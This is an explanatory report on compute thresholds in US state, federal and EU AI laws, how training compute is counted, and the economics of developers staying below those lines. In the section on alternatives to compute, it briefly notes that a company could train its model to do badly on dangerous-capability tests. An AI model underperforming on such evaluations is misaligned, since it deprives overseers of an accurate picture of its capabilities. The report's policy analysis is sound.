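# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and developers' incentives to train around them

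## What a training-compute threshold is and why lawmakers use one

A training-compute threshold is a number in an AI law that determines which models the law covers. The law's duties apply if a developer used more than that number of arithmetic operations to train a model, and most of them usually do not apply otherwise. Laws in California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The first such threshold was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office.

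Developers decide how much computation to use on a model, so they have some control over whether such a law applies to them. How much control they have depends on what the threshold measures.

### Operations, training and use

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for calculations with fractions. The laws set thresholds for the total number of operations, not for speed, which engineers write as FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled. An NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, and Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching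 10^26 in a week would take about 530,000 of these chips running at full speed.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts gradually as it processes text. Most of the computation happens in pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Post-training is all the training after that: fine-tuning on chosen examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces the attempts that score well. Inference is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. A single request uses a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, though a popular model may answer so many requests that inference eventually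 uses more than training did.

Post-training has long used little compute for the gains it gives. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of, while post-training methods could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They therefore favored counting only pre-training compute. Their paper dates from August 2024, just before developers began selling "reasoning" models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to later models.

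### Estimating the total: Llama 3.1 405B

For most language models a short formula gives the answer:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. The "backward pass", which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, only the parameters active for that token go into the formula.

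Meta published the inputs needed to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta reports. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

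The second method calculates compute from hardware use, multiplying chip-hours by each chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. The model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and Meta reports 38–43% utilisation.

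| Way of counting Llama 3.1 405B | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours × peak speed × 38–43% utilisation | 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours × peak speed, with no correction for utilisation | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The estimates in the first two rows are close. The chip-hours probably include time when the chips stood idle after faults. Meta says effective training time was a little above 90%, and subtracting a tenth lowers the second estimate to roughly 3.8–4.2 × 10^25. By the figure in the last row, this model would be over the 10^26 line if a rule counted the operations the chips could have performed, but it is well under the line if the rule counts only the operations they did perform.

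Outsiders rarely have such good inputs. *Estimation*, the method notes for the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, grades each estimate by its 90% confidence band: a factor of 3 either way when the details are public, 10 when some are missing, and 31 when the estimate rests mostly on guesses about hardware and training time. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which it built from second-hand reports, is in the least certain group. That band spans about three orders of magnitude, so a public estimate for a secretive developer's model often cannot show which side of a threshold the model is on. The developer knows, and can usually work it out before the run starts.

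### Scaling laws

Lawmakers took an interest in training compute because of what researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase training compute, and raise the parameters and data in proportion, a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls along a curve smooth enough to plan with. Before building Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained a series of small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best model size for each amount of compute, and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model very close to that. Meta also used runs thousands of times smaller to forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the forecast was slightly too low.

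Ability at a particular task tends to rise with compute, but less evenly than loss falls. Pistillo and colleagues recount that early versions of GPT-3 had almost no success at arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come largely from marking answers only as right or wrong, and that a graded score would show steady improvement. Pistillo and colleagues reply that for many purposes what matters is whether the answer is right.

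### What made compute attractive to lawmakers

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest account of why a regulator would choose training compute over other measures. Compute roughly tracks capability, and it is a single number that is easy to calculate. A developer planning a run on tens of thousands of chips has to budget for the compute in advance, so regulators can get the figure before the model exists, and duties such as protecting the model against theft can start during training. Companies that rent out computing power could also check the figure without seeing the model or its data.

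Cost also keeps universities and most start-ups well below the thresholds. The two authors estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run. They call their rental price of $1.80 an hour optimistic, and the totals do look low. At that price, the 30.84 million chip-hours Meta used for a 3.8 × 10^25 run would cost about $56 million, roughly twice what their estimate implies. Higher costs would, if anything, strengthen the barrier. It weakens with time, though, since they also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

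The alternatives look worse on several of these counts. Tests of dangerous capabilities come closer to what lawmakers worry about, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Researchers also disagree on what a good test is, and a company could choose lenient tests or train its model to do badly on them. By contrast, Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer cannot cut training compute without also cutting capability.

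### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and make the company examine it closely. The findings should then determine which safeguards the model needs.

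Other fields use thresholds in a similar way. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. On one reading, the AI Act largely fits this pattern too, because a provider above its compute threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

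### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to be useful. Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform larger ones. Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of openly available models, the best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Better data, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and longer reasoning at the time of use all raise performance but add little or nothing to the training compute counted. The threshold also doesn't account for safety training, so two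 models with equal compute fall on the same side of it even if only one has had such training.

She also finds that none of the policies justifies choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Scaling laws, which might supply a justification, predict loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than a hundred models. The 2023 executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one model had already exceeded it by a factor of six but, in her view, did not present a clearly new danger. A developer could have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set.

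The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks. It compares models by parameters, whereas the laws set their thresholds in operations, and a small model can use a lot of operations because developers now train small models on far more text than they once did. Meta says it trained its smaller Llama 3 models much longer than was optimal for their compute. None of the models in these comparisons is among those that Heim and Koessler listed in July 2024 as reported or estimated to be above 10^25 operations. The scores show that, well below the threshold, smaller models now reach results that once required larger ones, but not that any model below the threshold has caught up with the best models above it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* bases its defence of the thresholds on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most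 training compute.

Heim and Koessler responded to Hooker in the August 2024 version of their paper. They accept that compute is a poor gauge of risk, but argue that she overlooks the threshold's purpose as an initial filter, which can be crude if a better assessment follows. They also expect the link between compute and capability to loosen gradually, which would give regulators time to update the threshold before it becomes obsolete. Both the executive order and the AI Act provided for such updates.

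A threshold works much better as a first filter when it catches a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. Closer examination can release the harmless model, but the dangerous one may never be examined. The main remedy is to update the threshold often enough to keep pace with better algorithms. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two and a half years. Meanwhile, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that growing budgets will push more models over any fixed threshold each year, so the same threshold can cover too many models and still miss some dangerous ones.

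### Three reasons a capable model can fall below the line

One reason is avoidance, where the developer designs the training to stay under the line because of the law. Even the thresholds' defenders take this possibility seriously, as the title of *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) shows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to get comparable capability with substantially less compute, and puts the cost of fine-tuning at typically under 1% of the cost of pre-training.

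A model's training compute can also fall below the threshold without the developer intending it, because methods have improved or because the company wanted a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Heim and Koessler distinguish this from evasion, calling algorithmic gains "natural progress rather than active circumvention".

The third reason is that it is unclear what compute to count. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute. They would leave out post-training, but the AI Act's recitals (the explanatory text at its head) would include it, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Hooker asks how to treat a model that one company pre-trains and another trains further, or several models that work together as one product. Where the rules leave such points open, the same model can be above the threshold on one reading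 and below it on another, even if its developer changes nothing.

Distillation can fall under any of the three. A company may distil a large model into a small one because customers want cheap answers, or because the small one falls outside the law. In either case, someone has to decide whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total. The training record would look the same whatever the motive, so a capable model being below the threshold is not by itself evidence that its developer was avoiding it.

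## What the laws count towards the line and what they leave out

Since 2023, six main legal instruments have used a training-compute threshold to decide which AI models they cover. They differ on which operations count towards the total, and most only partly specify this.

| Instrument | Line (FLOP) | Further test | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Rescinded January 2025 |
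| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Act (EU) | 10^25 | None, but the Commission can designate models below the line | Duties on model providers apply since August 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | 10^26 | Same revenue test | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
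| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10^26 | Same revenue test | Signed July 2026; in force January 2027, main duties from January 2028 |

### The federal instruments

Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations in two provisions. One required companies to report to the federal government when they trained a model above that figure. The other identified models that could assist malicious cyber activity. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's note for the law firm Fenwick, explains that this second provision applied only if the training took place in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. Developers are learning to spread training runs over several sites, which might have kept a model outside that provision. The order did not specify which stages of training to include in the count.

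President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That same month the Commerce Department had included the 10^26 threshold in a rule on exporting the weights (the trained parameters) of AI models, and in May it announced it would withdraw the rule. The federal government has not replaced the threshold. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing of "frontier models", but according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, it set no compute figure and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify.

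### SB 1047 and the cost condition

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices on the day training began, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, while the dollar threshold would have risen with inflation.

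Both conditions had to hold, so a developer could have avoided coverage by staying under either one. At Heim and Koessler's probably low estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a company could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 before spending $100 million. If 10^26 operations had cost more than $100 million, the compute condition would have determined coverage. But as computing got cheaper, the cost condition would soon have set the effective compute threshold, which would have kept rising.

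The bill's duties were also heavier than those in the laws that followed. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and build the ability to shut everything down. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required a yearly outside audit from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

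### The definition the three states share

A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full text. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks, so a huge model that only predicts protein structures would probably be outside the law. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching its chips to integer arithmetic.

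The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". This rules out counting pre-training alone, the method Heim and Koessler preferred.

Compute also accumulates when a developer keeps improving one model. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases two upgrades, each after another 2.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The second upgrade has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, although no single run came close to the line. If the company instead trains a new model from scratch on text that the old one wrote, the count seems to start again from zero, because the statute lists only training done on the model itself. It does not list generating training data, training a teacher model or running experiments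 that the developer later abandons.

The word "include" leaves some room for argument, because the legislature did not write "include only". A prosecutor could claim that generating 20 trillion tokens of training text is part of the computing power "used" to train a model. A company would have a good answer, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to settle the question by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after, but it can only send recommendations to the legislature. When making them, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

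New York's definition, in the amended text on the New York State Senate's site, matches California's almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as closely tracking the other two. New York differs in that its Department of Financial Services may issue regulations to implement the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and so could clarify how compute is counted.

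### Who has to have used the compute

SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the line. Because of the word "intends", the law covers a company from the first day of a run it plans to take past 10^26 operations.

The definition of a frontier developer also refers to the compute that the particular person used. If one company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and an unconnected company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the finished model totals 1.2 × 10^26 and fits the definition of a frontier model. Neither company used that much, so on the more natural reading neither is a frontier developer. California could reply that the counting rule adds the original run to the later training, which would make the second company's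 figure 1.2 × 10^26, and the text does not rule out that reading.

If the two companies were cooperating, New York would have a better case than California. Its law defines a person to include joint ventures and any group acting in concert, and so does the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly. California's SB 53 has no such definition and mentions affiliates only for adding up revenue.

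### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill it passed in June 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the bill's definition of a frontier model. A model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model also qualified if its developer made it by distilling such a model and spent more than $5 million on compute, regardless of how many operations that took.

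The final law omits the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, a common practice in New York. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The amending bill repealed the original article and replaced it with one that does not mention distillation, and MultiState confirms that the final law leaves distilled models out of the definition. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

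If the clause had survived, it would have covered less than it seems to. The duties in the first text fell only on a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that distilled its own covered model would usually have met that test, but a rival that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would not. The definition of distillation was also limited to "supervised" techniques that give a smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that reinforcement learning with a larger model as the judge was not supervised, or that its small model was noticeably weaker.

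The cost test had a similar weakness. The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the "final training run", so money spent on earlier runs, experiments and data generation did not count towards either dollar figure.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties of its developer. If the fine-tuning used less compute but still cost more than $10 million, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause critical harm. Read literally, the definitions left out copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which were neither new covered models nor derivatives.

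The EU uses a proportion instead of a fixed amount. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk (the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm). Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so its cutoff is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore modify it with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for a new model with systemic risk, and still not become the provider of the modified model.

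The three approaches treat the same case differently. Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10^25, at a cost of perhaps $30 million. SB 1047 would have treated the company as the developer of a new covered model. Under the EU guidelines, the company is not the provider, because it used only 13% of the original compute. Under the three state laws, the modified model is a frontier model, but the company probably isn't a frontier developer, because it used less than 10^26 operations itself.

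### Cumulative compute in the EU

The AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's particular characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks.

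The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Act's annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model offered to 10,000 or more registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The American state laws contain no equivalent power, and a model below 10^26 is outside them however capable it is.

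Under the Act's recitals, the EU total includes computation for all activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines follow the recital and accept either of the usual estimates, based on token count or on chip-hours corrected for utilisation. They therefore do not accept the uncorrected chip-hour figure of 1.1 × 10^26 for Llama 3.1 405B.

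Harned suggests that a company could get around the Act by training a teacher model with more than 10^25 operations, never offering it in the EU, and selling only a student model that used less. He adds that the Commission's other grounds for classifying a model might defeat this. The counting rule also makes it harder, because the computation the teacher uses to generate the student's training data counts towards the student's total. The recital's list does not include the teacher's own training, which would normally take much more computation than generating the data.

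None of the laws counts inference after release. Ansari (2026) found this for the AI Act and Executive Order 14110 in *Beyond Training*, and the texts of the state laws show the same. The EU does count some inference before release, because it counts the compute used to run models that generate training data.

| Instrument | Post-training | Training the teacher model | Synthetic data | Discarded runs | Downstream modification | Inference after release |
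|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Left out |
| SB 1047 | Not specified for the original developer | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 FLOP if cost exceeds $10 million | Left out |
| RAISE Act, first text | Not specified | Not added, but a covered teacher's student was covered above $5 million | Not added, but could trigger the distillation clause | Left out of the cost test | Duties passed to a buyer of all rights in the model | Left out |
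| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Counted | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Added to the model's total; modifier probably bound only if it used over 10^26 itself | Left out |
| AI Act and guidelines | Counted | Not listed, though its output counts | Counted | Not listed in the recital | Modifier becomes provider above a third of the original compute | Left out |

### Competing principles for the count

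Companies and researchers have proposed fuller rules for the items the laws leave open. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published its rules in 2024. According to Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, these rules count only end-to-end training, leave out discarded branches and recomputation, and let the calculation vary with context. They consider the exclusions loopholes, since a developer could move much of a project into the exempt categories.

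Their own rule counts everything the developer spent on the project, including generating and filtering data, training a teacher model, and training alternative versions that the developer compared and dropped. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They object that this figure omits the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. The example is more complicated than they suggest, because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's own base model. A rule that counts teachers would need to avoid counting the shared part twice.

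Casper and colleagues propose two exemptions. The first covers compute behind models or data that others have released openly, partly because the figures are often impossible to find and partly because anyone can use those resources. To stop a company from publishing its own half-finished model and then leaving out the compute behind it, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released in, for example, the previous six months. The second covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, because a developer near the line would otherwise have a reason to skip it. They recognise that companies may label ordinary improvements as safety work, and would require an auditable justification for each exemption. The state laws do not exempt safety work, so refusal training counts like any other fine-tuning.

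The Commission's approach is between these two. It counts synthetic data, which a rule limited to end-to-end training appears to leave out, but its list does not include the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues would set separate thresholds for money and compute and let either one trigger the duties, whereas SB 1047 required both. The difference matters because a developer can substitute one for the other. It can pay people to write training data, which uses no chips, or generate the data with a model, which costs less money but takes a lot of computation. A developer can therefore escape a law that requires both figures to be high by lowering one, but has to lower both if either is enough.

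### One model, five totals

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company pre-trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, this training takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations. One of the company's older models, with 500 billion parameters, generated 20 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so generating them took about 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2 × 10^25, operations.

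The company had trained the older model on 15 trillion tokens, which took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. After pre-training the new model, it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including 2 × 10^24 on teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also used 1.5 × 10^25 on trial runs it abandoned.

| Counting rule | What goes into the total | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
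| Pre-training only (Heim and Koessler) | Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, as Casper and colleagues describe it | End-to-end training | At most 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Items listed in the state laws | Pre-training and post-training | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| EU recital | The same, plus synthetic data | 1.12 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | The same, plus the older model and abandoned runs, minus refusal training | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes |

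The model is far above the EU's 10^25 line however the compute is counted. In California, it is below the 10^26 line if only the listed items count, and above it if a court decides that generating the training data was part of training. The company may have chosen synthetic text without considering the law, but a company trying to stay under 10^26 could make the same choice, because each operation it moves from training into data generation drops out of the listed total.

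Recomputation could change the answer even without synthetic data. To save memory, engineers often throw away intermediate results during training and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Doing this throughout adds roughly a forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter per token on top of the usual 6. Pre-training would then take 9.6 × 10^25 operations instead of 7.2 × 10^25, and the total for the listed items would be 1.16 × 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out these repeated operations, while Casper and colleagues count them because the chips performed them. The state laws refer to the computing power "used", which favours counting the repeated operations, but they do not address the point directly.

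### Duties on a model and duties on its developer

A company's incentive to keep its next model below the line depends on whether an earlier model crossed it. Under SB 53, some duties apply to each frontier model. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models to the state within 15 days. The law encourages but does not require reports about incidents with models below the line. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in each transparency report.

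Other duties apply to the company. A person who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer, and the text has no provision for that status to lapse. A frontier developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. The retaliation rule covers risks from any of the company's foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and review it every year.

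New York and Illinois add costs that depend little on how many covered models a company has. To develop, deploy or operate any frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's expenses. Illinois requires an annual independent audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), that requirement begins on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

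A company therefore takes on many more new duties with its first model above the line than with its second. A large developer that keeps its next model at 9 × 10^25 avoids a transparency report and some incident reporting, and its published framework need not cover that model. It still needs the framework, and in Illinois the audit, because its earlier model was above the line. A company that has never passed 10^26 avoids all of these duties if it keeps its next model below the line.

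The revenue test reduces the duties and penalties that smaller companies face. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that a developer that meets only the compute test has to publish just a high-level transparency report. Such a company must also report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as do New York's. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) points out that employees can still sue over retaliation. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore cross the compute threshold in either state without risking a fine under these provisions.

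The state fines are small for large companies. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's original text allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same $1 million and $3 million limits for Illinois. The AI Act allows fines on model providers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million.

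Besides risking fines, companies have to pay for assessments and disclose information, and they may face bad publicity. Companies were already doing some of this work. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, though not all reported consistently. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to match all three state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, supports the states' emphasis on disclosure partly because it holds developers to such safety commitments.

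The split between model and developer duties matters most for distillation. A company that trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations and keeps it in-house is a frontier developer from the start of that run. If the company is large, its framework must cover the risks of using the teacher internally, and it must regularly send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state. But if the student it sells to the public was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, none of the three laws requires a transparency report for the student, even if the student performs nearly as well as the teacher.

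## When staying below a line pays, in theory and under other numeric rules

A developer planning a model near a compute threshold can compare the cost of the duties that come with crossing it to the profit it would give up by training a smaller model. Economists call this kind of threshold a notch, meaning a point where crossing by any amount brings a fixed extra cost. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes notches from kinks, where crossing changes only the rate at which the cost rises. Most income tax brackets are kinks, because a person who earns a dollar above the limit pays the higher rate only on that dollar. By contrast, a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations brings the same duties as one trained with ten times as many.

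Notches tend to produce bunching, with unusually many people or firms just below a line and a gap just above it. The sizes of the bunch and the gap help economists estimate how much people or firms will give up to stay below the line.

### One developer near the line

Suppose a developer's revenue from a model rises with the logarithm of its training compute, so that every doubling of compute adds the same amount. This is a rough version of the diminishing returns that scaling laws describe. If C is the compute used, c is the price of one operation and a is a constant for how much revenue compute brings in, then

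profit = a × ln(C) − c × C

One extra operation adds a/C to revenue and c to cost. Profit peaks where the two are equal, so the developer's preferred compute, C*, is a/c. A run of that size costs c × C* = a, so a is the amount the developer would spend on training if there were no law.

Now suppose a law sets a line, T, below C*, and crossing it costs a fixed amount K. Let r be the ratio C*/T. If the developer drops to the line, its revenue falls by a × ln(r) and its training bill falls by a × (1 − 1/r). The net loss is

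loss = a × (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

Dropping to the line pays when this loss is smaller than K.

Suppose a developer wants to spend $100 million on a run and complying with the law would cost it $2 million. Cutting back to the line pays if ln r − 1 + 1/r is less than 0.02, which is true up to a ratio of about 1.23. With a line at 10^26, a developer that wanted to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cut back, because doing so would lose it only about $1.6 million. One that wanted 1.3 × 10^26 would lose about $3.2 million by cutting back, so it would train the larger model and comply. These dollar figures are illustrative, and the compliance cost in particular is a guess, but the cutoff depends only on the ratio of compliance cost to training budget.

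| Preferred training budget | Compliance cost | Dropping pays if C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $200,000 (light law) | 1.07 × T |
| $100 million | $2 million | 1.23 × T |
| $100 million | $20 million (strict law) | 2.03 × T |
| $20 million | $2 million | 1.62 × T |
| $1 billion | $2 million | 1.07 × T |

The strict law costs 100 times as much as the light one, but the range of developers who would drop to the line is only about 15 times as wide. Near the most profitable amount of compute, a small cut reduces profit very little, and the loss then grows roughly with the square of the cut. Even a cheap law therefore gives some developers a reason to trim their runs, but only an expensive one would give a developer reason to halve its compute. Cutting a $100 million run by half would reduce profit by about $19 million, and cutting it to a third would reduce profit by about $43 million.

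A law that requires only published documents may be near the light end, while a law that can delay a release costs more. If a product earns $1 billion a year, each week of delay costs about $19 million in revenue, nearly the whole cost of the strict law in the table. The fourth row better reflects the EU's line, where training runs cost much less. The same compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget, so avoidance pays over a wider range.

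### What moves the cutoff

The compliance cost in the formula is only what a developer would save by staying below the line, which for many developers is less than the full cost of the law. If $1.8 million of the $2 million pays for duties that a company owes because it has already trained a covered model, training its next model at the line saves only $200,000, and the cutoff falls from 1.23 to 1.07. Start-ups below the state laws' revenue test also have little to save. Companies with large revenues that have never trained a model above 10^26 operations have the most to gain.

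Growth in training compute also limits the gain from staying below a line. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute used in training had been growing about fourfold a year. If a developer's preferred run grew at that rate, it would go from 1 to 1.23 times the line in less than two months. Even under the strict law, it would reach 2.03 times the line in only about six months. Staying below would then postpone compliance by one model, and a developer that expected to cross the line soon anyway would save little.

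A bank or a government agency may be more willing to buy from a developer that publishes the assessments a law requires, and the extra sales would offset part of the compliance cost. In the example, $1.5 million of additional profit from such customers would reduce the net compliance cost to $500,000 and the cutoff to about 1.11. Reputation has a similar effect if a company would lose staff or contracts by being seen to dodge a safety law. But reputation could also favor staying below the line, since a company that has to report safety incidents may get bad press that an uncovered competitor avoids.

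The revenue formula assumes that a slightly weaker model earns slightly less. That may be wrong at the frontier, where customers can switch quickly to the best model. If falling just behind a competitor loses a developer a large share of its sales, the developer has much less reason to trim its run. In a market where most customers want a cheap model that is good enough, the developer may prefer a run below the line anyway.

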